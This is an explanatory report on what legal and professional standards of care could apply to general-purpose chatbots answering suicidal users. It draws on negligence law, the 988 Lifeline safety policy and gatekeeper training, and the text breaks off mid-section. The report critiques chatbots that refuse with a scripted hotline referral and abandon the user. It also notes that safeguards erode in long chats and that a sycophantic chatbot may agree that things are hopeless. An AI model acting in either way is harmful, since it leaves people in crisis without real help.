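# Crisis-Line and Telehealth Standards of Care for General-Purpose Chatbots

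## What a standard of care is, and how chatbots came to meet people in crisis

A standard of care is the level of care that the law or a profession expects of someone in a given role. Surgeons, lifeguards and crisis-line counsellors all work under one. When a caller to the 988 Lifeline, the national suicide and crisis line of the United States, mentions suicide, the counsellor must follow a written safety policy on what to ask and when to send help. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, receive the same kind of message every day. Companies build these AI assistants for any task and do not market them as companions or mental health services. The maker's own policy and a handful of recent state laws govern their replies, but no licensing board or professional code does.

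Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) write in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, that clinicians "sign on to a duty of care" and to enforceable limits on when and how they act, while AI systems do not. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, does publish a protocol on suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide) and self-harm. It also describes internal procedures for judging how specific and imminent a risk is when a user or a third party reports a concern, and warns that Claude is no substitute for professional mental health care. But companies write such policies for themselves and can change them.

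### How negligence works

Negligence is the branch of civil law that makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. The person suing has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose a patient describes a plan to end his life, and his therapist changes the subject and books the next appointment for a month later. The patient dies before that appointment, and his family sues.

Duty is easy to establish here because taking on a patient creates a duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care toward someone. To show breach, the family must prove that the therapist fell below the standard of care, usually by calling another therapist to explain what a competent colleague would have done. To show causation, they must prove that the patient would probably have lived if the therapist had acted properly, and that the death was foreseeable enough for the law to hold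 the therapist responsible. The family must also show damage, which in this case is the death itself.

Causation is unusually hard to prove in suicide cases because American courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own independent act, so someone else's earlier wrong was not considered the legal cause of the death. Courts made exceptions, chiefly for defendants such as hospitals and psychiatrists who had custody of the person or a professional duty to prevent the suicide.

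When a suicidal person talks to a chatbot instead of a therapist, it is unclear what duty the company owes them. Without a duty, a negligence claim fails no matter how bad the chatbot's reply was. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, raised that question in court in 2025 when they sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

### Where the standard comes from

Courts use several measures to judge breach. The oldest is custom, meaning what others in the same line of work do. Custom is useful evidence but rarely decisive. In the standard example, a federal appeals case from 1932, two tugs had lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Working radios would have brought them the weather warnings, but few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires.

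Courts have traditionally deferred more to custom in medicine. A doctor who follows accepted practice has generally met the standard, because judges and juries are poorly placed to second-guess it. Licensing regulations, ethics codes and professional guidelines help to show what accepted practice is. Statutes can carry more weight. If a legislature orders a specific precaution to protect a certain group from a certain harm, many courts treat an unexcused violation as a breach in itself, though the person suing must still prove causation and damage.

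Very little of this exists yet for chatbots. Custom is a few years old and consists largely of what a few companies have chosen to do. By the logic of the tugboat case, a hotline number is not necessarily enough just because every major assistant offers one. Courts usually admit a company's internal policy as evidence but don't treat it as the legal standard. Chatbots don't belong to a profession whose members could testify about accepted practice. Statutes are therefore the most likely source of a firm rule, and legislatures have only started to write them.

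### Professionals, bystanders and whatever a chatbot is

In most American states, a stranger who overhears someone talking about suicide on a train has no legal duty to do anything. The common law imposes liability for careless acts much more readily than for failures to help. It makes an exception for special relationships, such as that between therapist and patient, in which one party is liable for failing to act.

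So a therapist, unlike the stranger, has to act, and she has to act as well as a competent therapist would. That is more than the ordinary good sense the law expects of everyone else. The usual justification is reliance, since she has presented herself as skilled and her patient has trusted her with a problem he might otherwise have taken elsewhere.

The law also has a middle position, in which a bystander who starts to help must take reasonable care and must not leave the person worse off. One could argue that a chatbot that answers a suicidal user at length over many nights has put its maker in this position, or that the chatbot offered conversation and never undertook to rescue anyone. Under either argument, the company is more than a bystander because it designed the product, and manufacturers owe their customers reasonable care in design even without a special relationship.

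The content of the conversations blurs the line further. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "gray advice" for output that may or may not replace advice only a licensed professional can normally give. Much of what a chatbot tells a distressed user is gray advice. A friend or a therapist could lawfully say most of it, but they would be held to different legal standards.

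### Levels of suicidal ideation

How to respond carefully depends on how close the person is to attempting suicide. Researchers led by Kelly Posner of Columbia University developed the best-known measure, the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), which ranks suicidal ideation in five levels.

| Level | What the person reports |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | A wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up |
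| 2 | Active but general thoughts of ending their life, with no method in mind |
| 3 | Active thoughts that include a possible method, without a worked-out plan or any intent to act |
| 4 | Active thoughts with some intent to act, without a specific plan |
| 5 | Active thoughts with a specific plan and intent to carry it out |

Level 1 is passive ideation, and the other levels are active ideation. The scale records suicidal behaviour separately, including preparations, attempts that the person or someone else stopped, and actual attempts. Many services use a short screening version to sort people by risk. In a common scheme, levels 1 and 2 alone count as low risk and level 3 as moderate. Levels 4 and 5 count as high risk, as does any suicidal behaviour in the past three months.

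All of this depends on somebody asking a follow-up question, because a person at level 5 may type the same sentence as a person at level 1. Asking about suicide in clinical settings does not induce suicidal thoughts and may reduce them, according to the research that Judd and colleagues review, though people sometimes worry that the question could plant the idea.

Even a well-run assessment predicts poorly who will die by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. A person's risk level can also change, sometimes within one conversation. Past behaviour is the strongest predictor, and most AI systems have no access to it. Some clinicians doubt that anyone should sort people into risk levels at all, because someone labelled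 "low" may act soon afterwards, and someone labelled "high" may get unneeded and harmful treatment after their distress has passed. A legal standard that required a chatbot to ask about suicide and respond sensibly to the answer would be more realistic than one that required it to get the risk level right, which clinicians cannot reliably do.

### How many people tell a chatbot

The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated in October that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. The technology newsletter Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is about 1.2 million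 people a week.

OpenAI cautions that its 0.15% estimate may change materially, that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that catching a useful share of them means accepting false alarms. Because the conversations are so rare, even a detector that seldom flags the wrong person can produce more false alarms than correct flags. In a hypothetical case where 1,000 of a million users are talking about a suicide plan, a detector that catches 900 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users will flag about 1,900 people, more than half of them wrongly. OpenAI's announcement gives no error rate for its own detector, so readers cannot tell how much false alarms inflate the 0.15%.

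The weekly figure probably also misses some people with suicidal thoughts. "Planning or intent" corresponds roughly to the top two levels of the Columbia scale, though OpenAI does not use the scale's terms. Someone who tells ChatGPT only that they wish they would not wake up is at level 1 and probably isn't counted, yet a crisis counsellor would want to ask them more. The number of people who bring any suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in a week could therefore be well above 1.2 million, even after subtracting the false alarms.

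Surveys cover a wider group, people who want emotional support of any kind, and their results differ mostly because they sample different populations. Pew Research Center (2026) polled 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that one in ten use chatbots for emotional support. *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (Pew Research Center, 2026) uses the same poll and reports a share of one in five for adults under 30. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study that included only adults who already use generative AI. Nearly a third of them had used it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health, as had almost half of those with severe psychological distress.

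More young people are asking chatbots for mental health advice. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had done so, up from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier, according to The Washington Times (2026). Of those who had sought advice, 91.7% called it somewhat or very helpful. The general public is less positive. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, found that 36% of US adults think chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for depression, while 17% think they do more to help. Both users' ratings and public opinion are weak evidence of whether the advice is safe, and public opinion is the weaker of the two.

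People who turn to chatbots for this kind of help often already have a therapist. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, questioned 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had turned to AI for comfort or advice. Most were already in clinical care. Their most common reason for using AI was not wanting to burden other people, which is worrying because one influential theory of suicide treats the belief that one is a burden as a cause of suicidal desire. The sample came from an online panel and included only people who had already used AI this way, so it cannot show how common the pattern is. But McBain and colleagues found something similar in a nationally representative sample: young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely to have asked a chatbot as well, and 63.3% of those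 who asked a chatbot had told nobody.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes one such case. Before she died, Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT and kept them from her therapist, parents and best friend. Her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, but attributed this to her job search.

These figures also matter legally, because courts give foreseeability great weight when deciding whether a duty exists. After October 2025, OpenAI could hardly claim that it did not expect suicidal people to use its product, because it had published an estimate of how many do.

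### Three kinds of chatbot

The law may treat a chatbot differently depending on what its maker built it to do. Purpose-built mental health chatbots come closest to a clinical service. Woebot delivered exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, and Wysa combines supportive conversation with structured exercises. Therabot is a generative model that its developers tuned with expert help and tested in a randomized trial. People who open these programs are looking for mental health help, and the makers have invited them to rely on the programs for it.

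Companion chatbots, such as Replika and the characters on Character.AI, are designed to sustain a social relationship with the user, or are able to. Several state laws define the term more precisely. The makers of these chatbots promise companionship, and any claim that they owe users special care would start from the attachment users form as a result.

General-purpose chatbots come with neither promise. Varadarajan and colleagues point out that a person can move from a practical question to an emotional one in the same window, without choosing a mental health service. Saltz and Leibowicz call this "off-label" use, after the term for prescribing a drug for a purpose its regulator has not approved. The comparison is slightly too favorable to chatbots, because a doctor still prescribes the off-label drug. Evidence from purpose-built programs is also hard to apply here. Trials have reported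 reduced symptoms in people with mild to moderate conditions, but they tend to exclude the people a crisis standard is meant for, those in acute danger.

These categories overlap. A general assistant that remembers its user and chats warmly every evening can do much of what a companion does, however its maker markets it.

### What it would take for a duty to carry over

Applying any duty of a counsellor or therapist to a general-purpose chatbot raises three questions: what conditions the duty depends on, whether a chatbot and its maker can meet them, and whether fulfilling the duty helps the person in crisis.

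The duty to call emergency services for someone about to attempt suicide presupposes that the helper can judge the danger and find out where the person is. A chatbot company may have only an email address and a rough location, and it has to pick out the true emergencies from a very large number of false alarms. Even if it can do both, some of the users in the most danger may stop confiding in the chatbot if they learn that a conversation can bring the police to the door. Saltz and Leibowicz heard from people who have lived through suicidal crises that some avoid helplines altogether for fear of an involuntary psychiatric hold. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, the more severe people's condition was, the less they wanted a chatbot to escalate a crisis.

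## The 988 Lifeline's suicide safety policy

Crisis lines had to decide what helpers owe suicidal strangers they can only reach remotely decades before chatbot companies did. The most detailed American policy on this is the safety policy of the 988 Lifeline, a network of more than 200 independent crisis centers that answer calls, texts and web chats. A federal agency, the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), funds and oversees the network, and the nonprofit Vibrant Emotional Health administers it. People have contacted the Lifeline more than 25 million times since July 2022, when 988 replaced a ten-digit number, according to Open Minds' *SAMHSA Awards $255 Million To Vibrant Emotional Health To Administer 988* (2026).

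Every center must have written rules consistent with the 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024). The policy took effect in December 2022, and the Lifeline last revised it in June 2024. Its next review was due by May 27, 2026, but the Lifeline does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2024 wording is probably still in force. A companion document, the 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024): Supplemental Guide* (2024), defines the key terms.

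Centers follow these rules as a condition of membership, and no statute makes them the legal measure of negligence. An earlier version, the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's *Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2010), carried a disclaimer that it was not meant to serve as a standard of care, because that standard depends on the facts of each case. The 2024 text has no such disclaimer. Even without such a statute, a court could use the 2024 text as evidence of what careful crisis counsellors do.

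### How the standards arose

The Los Angeles Suicide Prevention Center opened a round-the-clock hotline in 1962 and soon staffed it with volunteers. By 1971 the country had more than 200 crisis centers. Yet as late as the 1990s nobody had clear evidence that hotlines made callers less suicidal, as Draper and McKeon recount in *The Journey Toward 988*. (Both men helped write the background paper to the 2010 policy, so they are insiders telling their own history.)

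Congress paid for a national network in 2001, and the grant required the network's centers to take part in research. In 2003 and 2004, a team led by Brian Mishara listened silently to 2,611 calls and found that many counsellors did not assess suicide risk or did so only in part. In a separate evaluation led by Madelyn Gould and John Kalafat, 11.7% of callers got no suicide assessment.

Mishara's team heard 33 calls in which someone was clearly in the middle of a suicide attempt. Helpers sent emergency services in six of those calls, and in eight others the caller changed their mind. In nine, the caller refused help and the helper accepted the refusal. In the remaining ten, the helper neither tried to stop the attempt nor sent anyone. During one of these, a woman grew incoherent over an hour and stopped responding. The helper told her to call back later and hung up.

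All of these centers were accredited, and the network already had a procedure for locating callers in danger, but the helpers didn't follow the rules. Similarly, a chatbot company's publication of a crisis protocol doesn't guarantee that its chatbot will follow it.

In 2007, the Lifeline adopted common standards for assessing suicide risk. It then wrote its imminent-risk policy, which its committees approved in 2008 and which became binding in January 2012, though people usually date it to 2011. The current policy replaced both the standards and the imminent-risk policy.

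Practice seems to have improved. In 2012 Gould's team studied 491 imminent-risk calls at eight centers, and counsellors reported sending emergency services in 76.8% of the attempts in progress. In Mishara's sample the figure was 18%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Mishara's researchers listened in while Gould's counsellors filled in forms about their own calls, but the gap is very large.

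### What a counsellor has to do

Counsellors must ask everyone about suicide, including people who make contact about something else, such as a divorce. They must find out, in whatever words they choose, whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. The Supplemental Guide recommends asking within about the first five minutes of a call, or the first five to seven messages of a chat, because a person who has already made an attempt may need help before any further conversation.

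The Guide justifies asking everyone about suicide because they have contacted a service whose mission is suicide prevention. That reason does not apply to someone who opens ChatGPT to fix a cover letter. For a general-purpose chatbot, the sensible equivalent is to ask when something the user writes points toward suicide. This brings back the problem of false alarms, but they are less serious because a mistake leads only to one awkward question.

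If the person has had recent thoughts of suicide, the counsellor must complete a safety assessment based on four principles. Draper and McKeon list the signs a counsellor explores for each principle.

| Principle | What the counsellor explores |
| --- | --- |
| Desire | Suicidal thoughts and what drives them, such as hopelessness, psychological pain or feeling like a burden |
| Intent | A plan, preparations with a stated intent to die, or an attempt in progress |
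| Capability | Past attempts or self-harm, access to means, intoxication, trouble controlling impulses |
| Buffers | Reasons for living, people close by who can help, future plans, mixed feelings about dying |

Desire or capability alone suggests low to moderate risk. Desire combined with either intent or capability suggests moderate to high risk. When all three are present, the risk is high and buffers probably won't offset it. The Lifeline's experts chose this framework over a scored questionnaire, whose reliability they doubted. In 2007 they said the framework was meant to help counsellor and caller plan together, not to predict suicide.

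The list of buffers includes the person's engagement with the counsellor. This is awkward to apply to a chatbot, because a user who is deeply engaged with a chatbot may not be confiding in anyone else.

The policy also requires "active engagement", meaning deliberately building enough of an alliance with the person that they will help to keep themselves safe. The 2010 background paper describes two ways to fail at this. An authoritarian helper does most of the talking and tells callers what they must do, so they hang up. A passive helper only listens, and may leave callers more desperate than before. Counsellors should let people talk about their reasons for dying, because someone who hears only arguments for living may hide their suicidal thoughts or start defending them. By this measure, a chatbot that makes a hard stop, giving a hotline number and declining to continue, fails almost completely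 at active engagement.

The conversation should lead to a safety plan, ideally written, that covers warning signs, coping strategies, distractions, supportive people, professional help and ways to make the person's surroundings safer.

If the counsellor judges that the person is at imminent risk, they must look for the least invasive intervention that will keep the person safe. The 2010 policy gives examples, from mild to drastic. The caller might agree to steps that reduce the danger right away, or to have a relative step in. The counsellor might set up a three-way call with the caller's therapist, arrange a visit from a mobile crisis team (mental health workers who come to the person), or get the caller to an emergency room. The counsellor may request a police visit only if no gentler method is available.

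The policy permits involuntary emergency intervention, meaning a dispatch the person has not agreed to, only as a last resort. It is allowed only when an attempt is in progress, or when the person is at imminent risk and remains unwilling or unable to act for their own safety after the counsellor has tried to calm the situation and find an alternative. In either case, the counsellor must request the dispatch.

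The Guide defines "imminent" as a "close temporal connection" between the person's current state and actions that could lead to suicide, a phrase the Lifeline borrowed from Australia's civil aviation regulator. The Lifeline's committee refused to set a number of hours. In the 2010 paper's example, a woman who says she will end her life on her birthday in the coming week may count as at imminent risk, even if she is safe today.

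Sending help also requires knowing where the person is. As of March 2026, the network routed calls by approximate location, texts by area code, and chats by a zip code the user enters, according to GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report from Congress's auditors. Counsellors do not see a caller's precise location, but they can give emergency officials a phone number or, for a chat, an internet address, which the officials try to trace. A chatbot company with a user's account details may therefore be at least as able to locate that user as the Lifeline's own chat service, but it lacks the Lifeline's counsellors and their relationship with the local 911 center.

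After requesting emergency services, the center must confirm that responders reached the person. It can stay on the line until they arrive, or check with the 911 center, the emergency room or the person. If nobody made contact, the center has to try again another way, such as asking a relative to check. The 2010 paper cites a New York center where nearly a third of callers were never seen or transported after a dispatch.

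A supervisor, not just a colleague of the same rank, must be available at all hours to advise on these decisions. Ideally the supervisor approves a dispatch beforehand. A supervisor must also review every dispatch afterwards, voluntary or not, ideally within 72 hours. The review form covers whether the counsellor tried to get consent and exhausted the other options. The Guide explains that accountability is essential when someone has taken away a person's right to choose.

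Centers also have to build a formal relationship with their closest 911 center and with any mobile crisis team in their area, or document that they tried. If an area has no alternative to the police, the center has to advocate for one.

### Whether crisis lines help

For *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (2025), Gould and colleagues interviewed 437 adults who had called the Lifeline between April 2020 and August 2021, two weeks after each call. Psychiatric News reported in *Majority of Callers Say 988 Lifeline Saved Their Lives* (2025) that 88% said the call had stopped them from killing themselves. Nearly 72% said it had helped a lot, according to the digest *Most Callers Say 988 Suicide And Crisis Lifeline Saved Their Lives*.

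These numbers are encouraging, but the researchers could interview only people who were alive, reachable and willing to talk, and the study had no comparison group. All of the calls came before the switch to 988, although Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) presents the results as evidence about 988. Two-thirds of the callers had worked on a safety plan, and they were more likely than the others to say the call helped. That may be because safety plans work, or because callers who were already calming down found it easier to make one.

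The 2007 study by Gould and her colleagues followed 1,085 suicidal callers. Their suicidal feelings eased by the end of the call and were still lower about three weeks later, but about 43% remained at risk. Partly for that reason, SAMHSA began paying centers to call people back. When researchers interviewed suicidal callers who had received these follow-up calls, about 80% said the calls had stopped them from killing themselves. Neither study had a comparison group.

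Studies of typed conversations are closer to the chatbot case. Draper and McKeon report that 84% of people using the Lifeline's chat service had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 23% of its phone callers. In linked surveys filled in before and after the chat, two-thirds of suicidal users said it had helped, and nearly half felt less suicidal. People who gave up midway were presumably less likely to fill in the second survey, so the true results may be somewhat worse. A study of Crisis Text Line, a separate text service that later joined the 988 network, also found that nearly half of users felt less suicidal.

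Few crisis-line studies use stronger designs, and *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, found only two randomized trials. The nine phone-line studies in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a scoping review, all found less suicidal distress after the call, although they measured it in different ways. A RAND study from California, which Draper and McKeon cite, comes closest to testing the Lifeline's standards. It found that counsellors at Lifeline centers were much more likely to assess suicide risk than those at other crisis centers, and that their callers were less distressed by the end of the call. However, the two groups of centers may have differed in other ways too.

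Pew Charitable Trusts reports that from July 2022 to December 2024, suicide deaths among people aged 15 to 34 were 11% lower than earlier trends predicted, a difference of 4,372 deaths. The drop was 18% in the states that used 988 most, according to PolicyLab's *Meeting Adolescents’ Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* (2026). OrthoAtlanta's *988 Hotline Leads to Fewer Suicides Among Young People, Study Finds* (2026) reports a smaller decline, about 4.5%, among Americans over 65, who use the line less, and no similar drop among young people in England, where the national crisis line had not changed. This pattern is consistent with 988 saving lives, but it doesn't rule out some other change that affected young Americans in the same states.

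These studies mostly measure the whole service, so they can't separate the effect of asking about suicide from that of, for example, having a supervisor on duty. The counsellor's manner is a partial exception, since Mishara's team found that empathy, respect and working on the problem together were associated with better outcomes, and that active listening alone was not enough.

A referral alone looks weaker. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* describes a study of 654 Lifeline callers whom counsellors had referred to health care, of whom 41.9% followed through. The rate was 76.7% among those already in treatment and 26.1% among the rest. The reviewers rated the study at high risk of bias, but it suggests that a crisis referral, which is what chatbots most commonly offer, may not lead to care for most people who aren't already receiving it.

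### How often help is sent, and how well anyone can judge the risk

The Lifeline has long said that fewer than 2% of calls involve emergency services. Drapeau (2024) examined the source of that figure in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, a white paper for Vibrant. At centers that reported imminent-risk data between late 2019 and 2023, counsellors dispatched emergency services on 38,759 of 1,968,317 calls, or 2.0%. At the national backup centers, the rate was 1.7%.

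About 16,400 of the dispatches in the larger group were involuntary and about 16,800 were voluntary. In the other 5,600 or so, responders could not find the person, and the records do not show whether that person had agreed. Involuntary dispatches therefore made up between 0.8% and 1.1% of all calls.

Drapeau acknowledges that the centers supplying this data chose whether to take part, used the categories differently, skipped months and sometimes filed conflicting reports. Dispatch rates can also vary widely between centers. In a 2007 sample of four, they ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% of calls.

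Some of that spread reflects different callers and local services, and some probably arises because nobody can judge short-term suicide risk well. The psychiatrist Robert Simon argued in 2006 that no known risk factor predicts suicide over the short term and that the word "imminent" suggests a certainty that doesn't exist. Drapeau largely agrees and adds that two counsellors may read the same call differently. No study has tested whether assessing desire, intent and capability improves short-term prediction on a crisis line.

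*Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* followed 1,656 young people whom a Chinese hotline had rated as high risk. Within a year, 278 of them (16.8%) had carried out a suicidal act. The true share may be higher, because the callers whom the researchers lost track of had more often reported strong intent. Some of the others may have avoided an attempt because the hotline helped them. A high-risk rating is a very good reason to offer someone help, but it is a much weaker reason to send police to their home that night, since about five in six of these callers had no known suicidal act within the year.

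### The dispute over intervention without consent

Trans Lifeline, a peer-support hotline for transgender people, wants all involuntary dispatches to stop. *The Problem with 988*, a report by Leigh, Latty and colleagues that Trans Lifeline helped fund, makes the case for this, drawing on 210 survey responses and 26 interviews with people who have been through mental health crises.

Some of the people Leigh and colleagues interviewed described police violence, forced medication, assault and involuntary hospitalization after a hotline sent responders. Others lost jobs or became more suicidal. They argue that the danger is greatest for Black, LGBTQ+, disabled and poor people, and that counsellors expose callers to it based on barely reliable judgments of suicide risk. They cite a meta-analysis of fifty years of research in which trained professionals predicted suicide no better than chance.

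Leigh and colleagues also argue that the possibility of a dispatch does harm even when none occurs, because callers learn to hold back or don't call. One participant described the required questions as "this gate that you have to pass in order to receive the help". Another, who has constant suicidal thoughts, calls to stop them from becoming dangerous, but the word "suicide" alarms the person who answers. They want hotlines to disclose at the start of every contact that they might intervene, and to do so only with consent.

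A sample of this kind can show that serious harm happens but not how often. Leigh and colleagues' argument that 988 understates its dispatch rate is also unconvincing. They rely on state averages in which 3.6% of calls led to a police response and 16.9% to a mobile crisis team. Those figures mix 988 centers with others, and a mobile crisis team is often the gentler alternative that counsellors should look for under the policy.

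Their complaint about secrecy is more convincing. They filed a public records request with SAMHSA in July 2022 and received a partial answer two years later that included nothing about emergency interventions. Vibrant's white paper gives some counts, but only from the centers that reported them. Drapeau cites a 2023 poll of 5,052 adults in which 41% feared that using 988 would bring the police and 40% feared being forced to go to a hospital.

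In *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention…* (2024), a general response to critics, the Lifeline concedes that police encounters can injure or kill people in crisis, that discrimination makes the danger worse for some groups, and that an involuntary intervention can deter someone from seeking help again. It also calls the efficacy of a police response for preventing suicide questionable. Counsellors must now learn about these harms in training.

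It still defends the practice on three grounds. People in suicidal crisis usually have mixed feelings about dying, and someone who contacts a suicide prevention service presumably has some wish to live. Suicidal distress narrows thinking, so the person may not see other ways out. Psychosis or intoxication can impair their judgment further. On this view, a refusal of help during the crisis may not reflect what the person would want afterwards.

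Settling the argument would require comparing how people fare after an involuntary dispatch with how similar people fare without one. The centers generally can't make that comparison because, as Pew Charitable Trusts points out, they lack data on what happens to people after a contact. Without that evidence, the Lifeline's case for involuntary dispatch is strongest when an attempt is in progress, because the counsellor doesn't have to predict anything, and weakest when the person has made no attempt and the counsellor must judge the danger.

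The first of the Lifeline's three grounds and the rule to ask everyone about suicide both depend on the person having chosen a suicide prevention service. Someone who confides in a general-purpose chatbot hasn't made that choice, and may have picked the chatbot because it couldn't send anyone to them.

### Duties that need more than a conversation

The policy's duties differ a good deal in what a helper needs in order to carry them out.

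| Duty | What it takes beyond the conversation |
| --- | --- |
| Ask about suicide | Nothing |
| Complete a safety assessment | Nothing |
| Engage actively and make a safety plan | Nothing |
| Use the least invasive intervention | Nothing for steps the person can take alone; relatives, clinicians or a mobile crisis team for the rest |
| Call emergency services without consent | Someone to make the judgment, a location and a link to the right 911 center |
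| Confirm that responders made contact | Staff, and local services willing to share information |
| Keep a supervisor available at all hours | Trained senior staff |
| Review every dispatch | Staff, and a record of the conversation |

A chatbot can at least attempt all the duties in the first three rows by itself. Those duties also have the best evidence behind them, since most crisis-line contacts consist only of conversation. The company would be responsible for the staff duties. It could hire reviewers and supervisors, though 71% of the crisis centers that answered a SAMHSA survey report staffing problems. Local ties are the hardest to copy, because each 988 center builds them for its own area and a chatbot's users may live anywhere.

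The conversational duties still depend on the other duties. A counsellor asks whether the person has harmed themselves today so that, if they have, the counsellor can get them an ambulance. A chatbot can ask the same question, urge the user to call for help, and keep talking, but if the user refuses, it can do nothing more unless its maker has arranged a way to bring in another person.

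## Gatekeeper training, the standard for lay helpers

About two-thirds of people who die by suicide received no care from a mental health professional beforehand, but people at risk often show their distress to family and friends, as Chakouch, Martin and colleagues point out in *The Web-Based Recognise and Respond Gatekeeper Training Program* (2025). Gatekeeper training teaches relatives, friends, teachers, clergy and police officers to notice that someone may be suicidal, ask about it and connect them to help. Some clinicians and developers think a general-purpose chatbot should meet this standard, which is lower than a crisis counsellor's. One person Saltz and Leibowicz consulted for their primer asked whether chatbots could be "gatekeeper-equivalents" that ask questions and direct people to care.

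### Question, Persuade, Refer

Question, Persuade, Refer (QPR) is one of the most widely used gatekeeper courses. The psychologist Paul Quinnett developed it in the 1990s, and people often compare it to CPR, which laypeople learn so they can help until professionals take over. The course takes one to two hours, according to NREPP's *QPR Gatekeeper Training for Suicide Prevention*, an entry in a federal registry of prevention programs. Community Advocates PPI's *Question, Persuade, Refer Gatekeeper Training* stresses that QPR is not counselling or treatment, and that it aims to get the person at risk to professional care.

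In the first step, the gatekeeper notices warning signs, picks a suitable time and place, and asks directly about suicide. The course suggests wording for the question and prepares people for the likely answers, according to the Suicide Prevention Resource Center's summary, *QPR Gatekeeper Training for Suicide Prevention*.

Persuading means listening to the person's problems and then asking them to accept help, which they remain free to refuse. The protocol for the school trial *Saving and Empowering Young Lives in Europe (SEYLE)* argues that persuasion is compatible with informed consent and respect for a person's rights.

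QPR instructors teach that the best referral is to take the person to someone who can help. The next best is to get their agreement and make the arrangements, and the least preferred is to give them a number to call.

Suppose a football coach notices that Luis, who is 19, has stopped joking with his teammates and started giving his things away. After practice, the coach asks him whether he is thinking about suicide. Luis says he is, some nights. The coach listens, then asks whether he would talk to a counsellor. Luis says no, and the coach asks what puts him off. Luis explains that the last time he asked for help, he waited two months for an appointment, and then his mother found the bill. The coach knows that the college has a free counselling service with same-day appointments, and offers to sit with him while he calls. Luis agrees, as long as the coach stays.

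The coach's question matters because Luis's refusal had causes that somebody could fix. Refusals are also common. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) note that people with worse symptoms are less likely to want help, a pattern psychologists call help negation. They tested 17 chatbots and found that only 2.0% of the replies urging outside help asked what was stopping the user from getting it.

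### The argument against hard stops

In March 2026, researchers at Microsoft, several universities and LivingWorks, a company that sells suicide prevention training, proposed that chatbots should act like community helpers when a user is in crisis. They argue that some chatbots respond only with a templated hotline referral because this limits the developer's liability.

The researchers expect this avoidance to do harm in two ways. Some users have no realistic alternative to the chatbot, so a refusal leaves them with nobody to turn to. Others could go elsewhere but may lose the motivation to try. Someone who admits to suicidal thoughts for the first time and gets a scripted reply might reasonably conclude that telling people is a mistake. Because so many people use these products, the researchers think avoidance could worsen mental health across the population.

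They want developers to treat the chatbot as an early point of contact that calms the crisis and then helps the person reach more reliable care. They also want developers and regulators to work together on rules that allow this while limiting the risks.

Two of the employers involved have a commercial interest in the outcome. Microsoft makes the chatbot Copilot and would find a gatekeeper standard easier to meet than a clinical one. LivingWorks earns its money from gatekeeper training. These interests are a reason to check the argument carefully, but clinicians who don't have them also object to hard stops.

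Saltz and Leibowicz point out that "call 988" is not a safety plan, and that cutting off a conversation with someone in crisis may amount to abandoning them. They also think how a referral is made matters as much as the referral itself. In a warm handoff, the first helper connects the person directly to the next one, while a hotline number on a screen leaves the person to make contact alone. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which a warm handoff worked significantly better than an electronic referral.

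Search engines have shown hotline numbers for more than a decade with little objection, but people don't usually confide in a search engine for weeks before seeing one. McBain and colleagues, whom Saltz and Leibowicz quote, call the hard stop a possible "missed opportunity" because chatbots will routinely encounter suicidal users.

Still, a hard stop avoids some risks of a long conversation because its reply is fixed. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that safeguards are harder to maintain as a conversation gets longer, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its user may end up agreeing that things are hopeless. The clinical objections show that a hard stop is poor care, but not that a long conversation with a chatbot is safer. Nepal and colleagues note that nobody has tested which kinds of continued engagement best encourage people to seek help.

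### What gatekeeper training achieves

Whether gatekeepers help matters if chatbots are to copy them. The best-known American trial, *Randomized Trial of a Gatekeeper Program for Suicide Prevention* (Wyman, Brown and colleagues, 2008), randomly assigned 32 schools to receive QPR training early or later and followed 249 staff for a year.

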